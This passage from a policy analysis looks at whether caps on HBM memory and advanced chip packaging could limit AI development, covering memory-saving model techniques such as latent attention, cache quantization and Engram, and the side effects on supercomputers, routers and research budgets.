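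Neither package size nor wiring density would separate these products from accelerators. The larger version of Granite Rapids comes in a 70 by 105 millimetre package, bigger than the 80-millimetre square Intel uses as its reference for the previous class of AI packages. Granite Rapids also already has bumps only 45 microns apart.

The overlap is growing at TSMC as well. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors to run AI agents will raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If those processors are server CPUs, as seems likely, even a cap on CoWoS alone would start to affect ordinary data centres. Makers of network switches also want dense packaging for optical connections. Intel, by contrast, may be reducing the overlap. *Hot Chips 2026* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the company is turning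 away from EMIB for its own CPUs while selling it to others, which would make limits on EMIB more specific to AI.

A rule that applied only to packages containing both a processor and DRAM would still cover the Versal Premium Gen 2, an industrial chip that AMD is about to sell with up to 32 gigabytes of phone memory in the package. Its uses include test equipment, video editing and radar (LaPedus, *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*). The chip's memory delivers 288 gigabytes per second, less than a sixth of the bandwidth of a top gaming card, so a threshold on memory bandwidth could exempt it.

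With that threshold, the packaging rule would cover much the same products as a limit on HBM but could also include accelerators that use other kinds of stacked memory. Qualcomm plans to put stacks of phone memory beside the processor in its AI250, with samples due in mid-2027. An HBM quota might not cover those stacks, but an inspector at the packaging plant could count the finished accelerators.

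## Algorithms that need less fast memory

A government can cap the number of HBM stacks and accelerators, but developers can still change their models to get more work out of each one. Much of this effort has gone into shrinking the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its methods and gives away its models, has reported some of the largest savings.

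### Latent attention

When a language model produces a token, it uses attention to draw on the earlier ones. Each layer keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, used to judge how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The layer compares the new token's own list, called a query, with every key, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

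Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer stores eight sets of keys and values per token, with 128 numbers in each list and two bytes per number:

*2 × 80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token*

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure, about 328 kilobytes, for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model with the same dimensions. Llama already saves memory by making its 64 heads share the eight sets. With a separate set for each head, it would need 2.6 megabytes per token.

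DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, goes further. In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 multiplies the roughly 7,000 numbers that represent a token by a learned matrix, which reduces them to a "latent" list of 512. It stores only this list and 64 numbers that encode the token's position. Each of the layer's 128 heads has matrices that could turn the latent into a key and a value. Doing that for thousands of stored tokens would be slow, so the model instead applies the key matrix to the new query and compares the result directly with the latents.

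*61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token*

This matches the 70 kilobytes per token that Zhao and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3. Storing full keys and values for 128 heads of 128 numbers each would take 57 times as much memory. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, Llama 3.1 70B needs 42 gigabytes of cache and DeepSeek-V3 needs 9.

Latent attention requires more arithmetic. Each head compares a query with a list of 576 numbers instead of a key of 128, and overall does about four times as many operations. But all 128 heads use the same stored list, so the model performs about 240 operations on each byte of cache it reads, compared with eight for Llama. That is close to the 295 operations per byte at which an H100's arithmetic becomes the limit. Nvidia's H20 has much weaker arithmetic and reaches that limit at about 37, so on that chip latent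 attention saves space but little or no time.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in spring 2024, months before the US rule on HBM, so the rule can't have prompted it. Even without the rule, memory was expensive enough to be worth saving.

### Sparse attention

DeepSeek-V3.2 added sparse attention, in which a small scoring network rates the earlier tokens and the model reads only the cache entries with the highest scores. *HiSparse* (2026) points out that the model reads less but still has to store just as much, because the next token may need a different selection. The HiSparse system therefore keeps only a small working set in HBM and the rest of the cache elsewhere in the server. This doesn't change the results, but the server needs more ordinary memory.

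*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two next-generation models that also store less, because they merge neighbouring tokens into a single cache entry before choosing which entries to read. In a conversation of a million tokens, the larger one needs 10% as much cache as V3.2 and 27% as much arithmetic per token.

In September 2026 DeepSeek cut the cache again, to 890 bytes per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The new model lets many layers share one cache and stores most of it in four-bit numbers. Each new token takes only a quarter more arithmetic in a million-token conversation than in a 4,000-token one. When a user returns to an old conversation, the model recomputes part of the cache from the latest tokens instead of loading it from storage, so DeepSeek stores only an eighth as much data between sessions as it did with V4-Flash.

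| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | about 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.1 GB |

*The first three store 16-bit numbers. The last two also have a small cache of recent tokens, not included here, that does not grow with the conversation.*

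DeepSeek reports a 437-fold reduction since its first model in January 2024, or nearly tenfold a year. That could make accelerators without HBM more useful for decode. The cancelled version of Nvidia's Rubin CPX, with graphics memory instead of HBM, could have read V4.1-Flash's cache for 128,000 tokens in 0.06 milliseconds. A Rubin with HBM4 takes 0.47 milliseconds to read DeepSeek-V3's cache for the same number of tokens. Both chips must still read the model's weights.

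It is hard to tell how much the smaller cache reduces quality. V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash overall, but it has almost twice as many parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those changes could easily hide a loss. DeepSeek calls the loss from individual steps, such as the four-bit cache, marginal or negligible. It also acknowledges that the model trails the largest ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, though that may be due more to the model's size than to its cache.

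### Fewer bits per number

Developers can shrink an existing model's cache by rounding the numbers in it, a technique called quantization. Rounding them from 16 bits to four would reduce Llama 3.1 70B's cache to 82 kilobytes per token, not much more than DeepSeek-V3's at full precision.

Simple rounding works badly because a few numbers in each list tend to be much larger than the rest. Google's method, which *TurboQuant* (2025) introduced, first rotates the list mathematically, spreading the large numbers across all the others. The results follow nearly the same bell curve every time, so one short table of preset levels works for any list: eight levels for three bits, or sixteen for four. *PolyKV* (2026) gives the guarantee:

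*average squared error ≤ 2.7 ÷ 4^bits*

The error is at most about 1% of the squared length of the original list at four bits and 4% at three. No method could lower this limit by more than a factor of 2.7.

Small errors in a four-bit cache can still make answers slightly worse. *UltraQuant* (2026) tests a four-bit version for AI agents and replaces the preset levels with levels fitted to a model's real keys. This reduced the squared error in the keys by 10% and raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 1.2 points, so the preset levels had probably reduced accuracy somewhat. *RateQuant* (2026) gives more bits to the heads that matter most. In tests of how well several models predict Wikipedia text, this recovered half to three-quarters of the quality that TurboQuant loses at three to four bits.

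DeepSeek reduces the loss by rounding the cache during the later stages of training, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. DeepSeek keeps eight bits for the most recent tokens, where rounding does more damage.

Rounding the weights saves even more memory in large models. DeepSeek's recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. V4 stores each expert parameter in four bits. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill 12 Rubins at 16 bits each. If nearly all of them belong to experts, four-bit storage reduces that to three. Current chips do this four-bit arithmetic no faster than eight-bit arithmetic, so for now the benefit is entirely in memory.

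Numerical precision can't be reduced much further. Storing each number in four bits instead of 16 halves the memory twice, and only two more halvings remain before each number has a single bit.

V4.1-Flash also reads its weights less often. A small helper model predicts the next five tokens, and the main model checks several of these predictions in one pass. If three are right, the main model produces at least three tokens from one reading of its weights. Wrong predictions waste arithmetic, so the software checks fewer predictions when the system is busy.

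### Keeping knowledge in ordinary memory

Some of a model's knowledge can be stored outside HBM. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a large table that DeepSeek adds to a few layers of a model. The model uses the last two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", to look up an entry, then weights that entry according to the context.

A server can fetch Engram entries in advance because the text alone determines which ones it needs. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, selects the experts for each layer only when it reaches that layer, so the server has to keep all of them in fast memory.

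Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens, using the same amount of arithmetic per token. In one, they replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer with an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters. The Engram model scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.4 versus 57.4), and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (55.9 versus 50.9). When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept only 29% of its score on a trivia test but 93% on a reading test, so the table evidently holds mostly facts.

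Smaller models performed best with 20 to 25% of their idle parameters (those not used for a given token) moved into the table. With about 60% moved, a model still did about as well as one without Engram. If this holds for large models, a developer very short of HBM could move more than half of these parameters to ordinary memory.

Cheng and colleagues tested the speed by putting a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory and attaching it to models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.9% and 2.8%, respectively. The test measured only speed, using small models and texts of at most 1,024 tokens. But DeepSeek has since used Engram in V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion parameters in such tables and 552 billion others.

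At one byte per parameter, those tables take up 196 gigabytes of ordinary memory, about as much as 12 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The same amount of HBM would use about three times as much wafer capacity, so using ordinary memory instead should leave more memory for other buyers if manufacturers then make less HBM. Several servers could also share one copy of the tables, as *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes.

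### Saving memory in training

Most of these methods help with running models and with reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of decode, but they help much less with the initial training on existing text. Engram saves no HBM at that stage, because Cheng and colleagues spread its tables across the accelerators during training.

Mixture-of-experts models need much less arithmetic to train. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters to store, so at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training it would take almost 11 terabytes of memory, compared with just over 1 terabyte for the 72-billion-parameter model. This makes the design a poor fit for a developer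 with plenty of processors but little HBM. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 16-bit ones.

Spreading the experts over many chips also requires a fast network, because each token's data has to travel to the chips with the right experts and back. In an example of running the model, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the transfers alone would limit each user to 67 tokens a second over 400-gigabit network links. The links inside Nvidia's GB200 racks are 18 times as fast and would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200.

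Recomputation saves memory in any kind of model. Training first runs the data forward through the layers and then works backward to find the correction for each weight, which requires the intermediate results from every layer. In a model with 64 layers, a developer can save the results at only every eighth layer and rebuild the rest eight layers at a time. The accelerators then hold about 16 layers' worth of results instead of 64. Repeating the forward pass raises the total arithmetic by about a third, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. DeepSeek-V4's training software lets developers choose which individual results to recompute, so they can avoid repeating those that take the most computation.

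The method that updates the weights can also save memory. The most common one, Adam, keeps two running statistics per parameter. For most of V4.1-Flash's parameters, DeepSeek uses methods that keep only one. If each statistic takes four bytes, this reduces memory use from the usual 16 bytes per parameter to 12.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. This is good evidence that developers can work around slow links, though people often cite it as proof that they can manage with weaker hardware in general. It shows little about training without HBM, because the H800 had as much HBM as the H100. The cluster's small size is more worrying for a regulator. At five stacks per chip, it contained about 10,000 stacks of HBM, less than 0.1% of what Chinese companies stockpiled before the US rule.

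### More output from each stack

Suppose a company wants to serve 1,000 conversations of 128,000 tokens each at once. With Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, the weights take 140 gigabytes and the caches take 42,000, enough to fill 147 Rubin GPUs. With V4.1-Flash at four bits per weight, the weights take 276 gigabytes and the caches take 114, which fit in two Rubin GPUs. This comparison counts only memory capacity, and a company still using Llama would probably round its cache to fewer bits too, but it gives a rough idea of how much more a capped supply of HBM could do in 2026 than in 2024.

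The saving depends on the number of conversations. With only ten, Llama would need about 560 gigabytes and V4.1-Flash 277. Further compression of the cache will bring smaller gains, because the weights now take up most of the space. Even eliminating V4.1-Flash's cache entirely would only reduce the memory needed for 1,000 conversations from 390 gigabytes to 276.

Developers have used part of the savings to offer longer conversations. *SparDA* (2026) notes that V4 cut the cache per token about tenfold compared with V3.2 but allows conversations eight times as long. A conversation of the maximum length therefore needs about 80% as much memory as before. Cheaper output also attracts more users, so better algorithms may not reduce demand for HBM.

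Under a cap, this extra demand would raise the price of legal stacks but could not increase their number. It would also increase the rewards for smuggling and for building accelerators with other kinds of memory.

Better algorithms affect export controls differently because both sides can use them. A Chinese company with few stacks can use DeepSeek's methods to serve more customers, but so can an American company with many, and DeepSeek has made that easy by publishing them. If both get ten times as much from each stack, the American company keeps its relative lead. That may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it does little to help one that wants to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability.

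### How fast does a hardware limit lose force?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper adds that Anthropic did not publish how much each new algorithm contributed.

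A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months at 40% of peak speed. Those chips contain about 160,000 stacks of HBM. That is far too few for a cap on world production to prevent the run, since halving the supply would still leave millions of stacks a year.

But an AI company uses only a small part of its computing for the final training run. At $2 per chip per hour, this run would cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 and finds that it is growing about fourfold a year. Most of that money must go to experiments, other training and serving customers, which a cap would affect first.

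Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the need falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to cancel out a cut in hardware is easy to calculate:

*years = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly improvement)*

| Compute needed for a fixed capability falls by | Halving of hardware offset after | Tenfold cut offset after |
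|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 8 months | 25 months |
| 10 times a year | 4 months | 12 months |
| 20 times a year | 3 months | 9 months |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. One estimate, discussed under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, amounts to a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year. A participant in that discussion thinks this is too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Even if costs fell only threefold each year, they would fall a long way in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

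Algorithms that need less hardware are a serious problem for any rule that tries to keep a particular capability out of reach. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese agreement, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, hiding one becomes easier. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the strongest may have needed more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reduce this threefold. That would still leave 10²⁶ operations, and the 32,000 H100s needed to perform them would be hard to hide.

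A limit meant to slow progress holds up better. If hardware would otherwise grow 1.8-fold a year, about as fast as TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow, and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute (hardware times software efficiency) would grow 29-fold in two years. With hardware frozen, it would grow ninefold from algorithms alone. Developers would then be about a year behind, or about six months if algorithms improved tenfold a year. That delay may be worth having, though progress would continue.

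The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips also slowed the search for better algorithms. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour and research compute:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*

In this model, halving research compute slows software progress by 27%. AI systems now do part of the labour, and they run on accelerators too, so labour could also fall. If it fell by half as well, progress would halve. The exponents are rough guesses, and Tadepalli trusts the general conclusion, that regulators should pay attention to research compute, more than the exact equation. A company could also protect its research by serving fewer customers.

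Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic innovations bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. Developers under a strict cap would benefit less from those methods and would have trouble discovering them.

Limits on HBM are likely to weaken faster than limits on arithmetic, because developers can combine general efficiency improvements with methods that specifically save memory. Latent attention and recomputation both use less memory by doing more arithmetic, which would suit a company if the government limited its HBM but not its processors. Regulators could compensate by lowering the HBM quota every year. But to set the quota, they would need to know how much work companies get out of each stack, and they would depend on the companies for that information.

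## Supercomputers and network equipment that use the same parts

A cap on HBM would also affect buyers outside the AI race, mainly supercomputing centres, makers of internet routers, and makers of programmable chips for equipment such as radar. They buy little HBM, but many have no equally good replacement.

### Why simulations need fast memory

Three of the largest scientific computers depend on HBM. Fugaku, at Japan's RIKEN research institute, uses Fujitsu's A64FX processor, which has four HBM2 stacks and no other main memory. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU with eight HBM stacks. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, uses Intel GPUs with eight stacks each and Intel CPUs with four each.

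A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and stores the temperature, pressure and wind for each. At every time step the computer reads each cell and its neighbours, does a little arithmetic and writes the new values. If each new value is a weighted average of the old one and its six neighbours, computing it takes seven multiplications and six additions. Scientific codes usually store numbers in 64 bits, so the computer fetches 8 bytes and writes 8 back for each value, assuming the neighbours' values are already on the chip. The code therefore performs about 0.8 operations per byte of data moved.

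Each GPU in the Aurora supercomputer can do 29.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second and read 3.27 terabytes a second from memory. The averaging code does about 0.8 operations for each byte it reads, so memory speed holds it to at most 2.7 trillion operations a second, 9% of the GPU's peak. Language models do about one operation per byte when they produce text for a single user, so they need hardware similar to what the averaging code needs.

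Programs that simulate air flow, explosions and nuclear weapons work similarly, but often on less regular grids. Shipman, Swaminarayan and colleagues (2022), in *Early Performance Results on 4th Gen Intel(R) Xeon (R) Scalable Processors*, describe two such programs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, xRAGE and FLAG. Most parts of xRAGE perform between 0.001 and 0.2 operations per byte. The program adds cells where the physics is complicated and removes them elsewhere, so the processor spends most of its time finding and moving data. In one typical run, arithmetic on decimal numbers made up 6% of the instructions.

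*Comparative evaluation of bandwidth-bound applications on the Intel Xeon CPU MAX Series* (2023) points out that Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, is a poor guide to how much memory bandwidth most real scientific programs need. A regulator who judged supercomputers by their Linpack scores would underestimate what they would lose without HBM.

### How much faster is HBM?

Intel sold one generation of server processor both with and without HBM, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Shipman and colleagues ran the same programs on early samples of both. The HBM version was rated at about five times the memory bandwidth of the other.

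| Test | Speed with HBM compared with DDR5 |
|---|---|
| xRAGE, asteroid impact, 3 million cells | 1.29 times |
| xRAGE, asteroid impact, 6 million cells | 1.66 times |
| xRAGE, asteroid impact, 16 million cells | 2.14 times |
| FLAG, shock wave, mesh moves with the material | 1.81–2.16 times |
| FLAG, shock wave, fixed mesh | 1.47–1.74 times |

The laboratory got these gains without changing its programs. The gains are well below five-fold partly because a CPU can't request data fast enough to use all of HBM's bandwidth. In *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer*, Ibeid, Narayana and colleagues (2025) measured 680 to 840 gigabytes per second from HBM on Aurora's CPUs, against a theoretical maximum of 1,430. The DDR5 on the same processors delivered 235 to 245, about a third as much as the HBM.

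HBM also has disadvantages. Ibeid and colleagues found that an otherwise idle processor waited about 20% longer for a single item from HBM than from DDR5, so programs that read small amounts from scattered places in memory can run better on DDR5. The HBM servers at Los Alamos had half as much memory as the DDR5 ones. The lab's simulations often need at least half a petabyte, which would fill more than 31,000 HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

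Programmers can save some HBM by choosing carefully what to keep in it. *Heterogeneous Memory Pool Tuning* (2025) tested a program that adds two long lists of numbers and stores the result in a third. The program ran as fast with one of the input lists in DDR5 as with everything in HBM, and it used a third less HBM. It ran much slower with the result in DDR5 instead. Real simulations have many lists, so finding the best arrangement takes work.

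These tests suggest that a laboratory's simulations would take 1.3 to 2.2 times as long if it had to replace HBM CPUs with DDR5 ones. That slowdown matters, but it is much smaller than the one from moving a chatbot service to slow memory. GPU machines would lose far more performance. In Aurora, for example, the six GPUs in each computing unit have 35 times the peak bandwidth of the DDR5 attached to the unit's two CPUs.

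Graphics memory might be a better fallback for some of this work. An RTX 5090 gaming card can do only about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but the averaging code would need only 1.5 trillion to use all of the card's memory bandwidth. In theory, two cards could match one of Aurora's GPUs on that code. Together they would hold only half as much data, and research centres would compete with gamers for the cards.

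### How many stacks do supercomputers use?

El Capitan contains about 356,000 HBM stacks. Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), each with four MI300A processors. With eight stacks per processor, the 44,544 processors have 356,352 stacks in total.

LLNL's figures imply slightly more stacks. It lists 5,760 tebibytes of total memory and 512 gibibytes per node, which works out to 11,520 nodes and about 369,000 stacks. It also lists 90 cabinets, while Lockwood lists 87. At 128 nodes per cabinet, the three extra cabinets account for the whole difference. Three smaller systems of the same design contain another 53,000 stacks in total.

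Aurora has more. Ibeid and colleagues describe 166 racks, each with 64 computing units. A unit has 48 stacks on its GPUs and eight on its CPUs:

*166 racks × 64 units × 56 stacks = 594,944 stacks*

No reliable count of the world's yearly output of stacks is public, but the size of the market gives a rough estimate. If buyers paid $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the $35 billion they spent in 2025 bought 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes. At 24 gigabytes per stack, a common size that year, that is roughly 100 to 120 million stacks.

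| Machine | Processors with HBM | Stacks | HBM, million GB | Share of 2025 output, by GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 158,976 | 636,000 | 5.1 | about 0.2% |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 356,000 | 5.7 | about 0.2% |
| Aurora | 84,992 | 595,000 | 9.5 | 0.3–0.4% |

*Shares calculated from the estimate of 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes.*

All three machines together contain less than 1% as much HBM as was made in 2025. Their memory would be enough for about 70,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, fewer than fit in two 100-megawatt data centres. The machines took up larger shares of HBM production when they were built, because the market was much smaller.

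Even if the many other scientific machines together held ten times as much HBM as these three, and their owners replaced them every five years, they would need about 40 million gigabytes a year, or less than 2% of 2025 output. A government could set that much aside without weakening a cap on AI much.

Without a reserved supply, scientific supercomputers could become much more expensive. At $15 a gigabyte, El Capitan's HBM would cost about $86 million. If a cap raised the price five-fold, the memory would cost an extra $340 million, more than half the roughly $600 million the US government agreed to pay for the whole machine. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have to build a smaller computer.

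### Why some routers need HBM

A router receives packets of data on many links and sends each one out on another. If more packets arrive for a link than it can carry, the router has to store some of them or throw them away. When a sender notices that packets are going missing, it slows down, but the news takes time to reach it. Meanwhile, the router needs enough packets in storage to keep the outgoing link busy. For many years engineers used a simple rule:

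*buffer size = total link speed × round-trip time*

APNIC's *Sizing router buffers* (2023), by Sharada Yeluri, an engineering director at the router maker Juniper, applies the rule to a chip that handles 14.4 terabits per second. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the chip needs to store 1.44 terabits, or 180 gigabytes. (The article gives 144 gigabytes, apparently from an error converting bits to bytes.) That would take eight of the 24-gigabyte HBM3 stacks the article describes, and a router chip has no room for them because network connections fill its edges.

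Designers have found ways to use much less buffer memory. Researchers at Stanford argued in 2004 that when many independent connections share a router, the buffer size can be divided by the square root of the number of connections, because they don't all speed up and slow down together. With 10,000 connections, the 180 gigabytes would fall to 1.8. Router makers were slow to rely on this, since the number of connections changes constantly and some customers can't tolerate lost packets.

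Many high-end routers now keep most packets in memory on the chip and send only the longest queues to HBM. Yeluri estimates that if no more than a quarter of the traffic is congested, one HBM3 stack is enough for a chip handling 10 terabits per second. The stack could hold about 77 milliseconds of the congested traffic, roughly the time a packet needs to cross the United States and back. An accelerator often has eight stacks.

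Cisco's Q200 network chip handles 12.8 terabits per second and has 8 gigabytes of HBM. That memory can hold only 5 milliseconds of traffic at full speed, so the design works only if most packets never need it.

Switches inside a data centre can usually do without HBM, because a round trip there takes only 30 to 50 microseconds. Under the old rule of buffering one round trip's worth of traffic, a chip handling 7.2 terabits per second needs at most 45 megabytes. According to Yeluri, a large 3-nanometre chip can hold 256 megabytes if the designer gives 15 to 20% of its area to memory. That is enough to buffer 284 microseconds of traffic, which is several times what a data-centre switch needs but far too little for a link across a continent.

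If router makers lost access to HBM, internet providers could leave more spare capacity on their links, which would make congestion less common but require more equipment. Designers might also go back to other external memory. For the 10-terabit chip, writing and reading a quarter of the traffic takes about 625 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Five GDDR7 chips could supply that, but they would hold less data than one HBM3 stack and take up more of the router chip's crowded edge.

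### Routers built for AI

Part of the demand for router HBM comes from AI. Broadcom sells its Jericho4 chip, which handles 51.2 terabits per second, largely for connecting AI data centres. Converge Digest describes it as a companion to Broadcom's Tomahawk switches in AI networks. AI clusters often use RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), in which one machine writes directly into another's memory. RoCE works badly if the network loses packets, so a receiver running out of space signals the sender to pause.

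When the sender is far away, a request to pause takes longer to stop the data. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back, and at Jericho4's full speed another 6.4 gigabytes arrive in that time. The chip can't store this much in its own memory, but one HBM stack could. All About Circuits reports that Broadcom uses HBM buffers for this reason and supports lossless connections over more than 100 kilometres.

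Broadcom has not disclosed how much HBM each Jericho4 carries. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* describes a very large network with 4,500 of the chips. If each had four stacks, the network would use 18,000 stacks, enough for only 2,250 accelerators with eight each.

Exempting all routers would therefore release little HBM to AI companies, but it could still help them. Under a cap, a developer might want to join older accelerators at several sites into one large training cluster, and Jericho4 is designed for such links. A government trying to limit the largest training runs would have a reason to treat routers used this way differently from those used by internet providers. However, both can use the same chip, so the government would have to check who was buying them.

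### Programmable chips and optical links

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after buying it. Engineers use FPGAs where a custom chip would cost too much or take too long to design, as in radar, network security and test equipment. AMD and Altera both sell versions with up to 32 gigabytes of HBM2E. A hundred thousand of the 32-gigabyte chips would use a little over 0.1% of the HBM made in 2025.

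AMD is already moving some of these customers to other memory. Its Versal Premium Gen 2 uses the type of memory used in phones and has about a third of the bandwidth of AMD's HBM version. That will be enough for some customers. Others would have to redesign equipment that they expected to sell for ten years or more. A small maker of radar systems can't easily persuade SK Hynix to keep making an old type of HBM.

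Optical links need dense packaging but not HBM. A data-centre switch normally sends electrical signals across its circuit board to small modules at the front, which turn them into light. Fast signals lose a lot of energy on the way. Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, so signals travel only a few millimetres. Nvidia said its first switches of this kind would use 3.5 times less power for their optical connections. TSMC has developed a process that stacks an electronic die on an optical one, and planned to use it in CoWoS packages from 2026.

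AI clusters are the main early market for these switches, so a limit on CoWoS that slowed their production would mostly affect AI. The harm to other users could grow if telephone companies and ordinary data centres adopted the same packages to save electricity. A limit on HBM alone would avoid this problem.

### Research centres in 2026

Even without a cap, research centres were already having trouble buying computers in 2026, mostly because of ordinary memory. *Current Challenges in the Global IT Market* (2026), a February notice from the British university purchasing consortium SUPC, warned that suppliers were honouring some quotes for only a few days. *Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays*, from the IT department at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus, told departments to expect servers and storage to cost 20 to 40% more and take 12 to 26 weeks or longer to arrive.

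Grants often fix a project's budget before it buys its equipment. Suppose a researcher has $500,000 for servers that cost $25,000 each when the grant was written. A 40% price increase reduces the number they can buy from 20 to 14. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that by November the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory had tripled, so the same grant would buy six. Some manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. Financial firms paid anyway because the computing was worth it to them, but few universities could do the same.

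Universities tried to limit the damage from the memory shortage. UBCO IT bought standard PCs in bulk and began working with researchers on how the shortage affected their grants, while UBC ARC, the same university's research-computing service, offered help to anyone affected. University of Illinois' *IT Server and RAM Shortage* advised departments to consider keeping old equipment longer. The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* cites a report in Nature that the shortage was hurting poorly funded laboratories and pushing researchers to develop methods that need less memory.

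A cap on HBM could help most of these buyers if memory makers moved wafers back to DDR5, but it would hurt the much smaller number of scientific computing centres whose machines use HBM.

Chip design is also a problem for supercomputing centres, because Nvidia has given more and more of each chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Its B300, a 2025 accelerator, can do only about 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations a second, less than a twentieth of what the H100 can do. The averaging code would need 6.5 trillion a second to use all of the B300's memory bandwidth, so a laboratory that bought the chip for its HBM could use less than a fifth of that bandwidth when running the code.

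Nvidia's Rubin generation is faster at 64-bit arithmetic again, according to *Blackwell-Hardware in der Auslieferung* (Schilling, 2026). *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reports that Nvidia promoted this to scientists in June 2026. In November, Nvidia announced the Rubin HPC, a version for science with more than 50,000 general-purpose cores instead of about 28,000. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it will ship in 2028. AMD's rival MI430X should arrive in 2027, according to *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (Guyot, 2026).

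Some scientists think they can use AI chips as they are for 64-bit calculations. The Ozaki method splits each 64-bit number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces with fast low-precision circuits, and adds up the results. This is like working out 1,234 × 5,678 from products of two-digit numbers. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, argues that a newer version of the method can give full 64-bit accuracy using eight-bit arithmetic, according to ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026).

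AMD disagrees, saying that such methods suit fewer than 10% of scientific workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). Neither side is neutral, since AMD is selling a chip with real 64-bit circuits and RIKEN has chosen Nvidia GPUs for Fugaku's successor. But AMD is probably right that the method does little for programs like xRAGE, which spend most of their time moving data. If it does triple memory use, it would also be a bad choice for a laboratory with limited HBM.

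### Would exemptions work?

To protect these buyers, an exemption would have to guarantee them a supply of HBM at a reasonable price, because permission to buy it helps little if AI companies have already bought it all. For instance, the exemption could require memory makers to offer 2% of their output to approved buyers at last year's average price.

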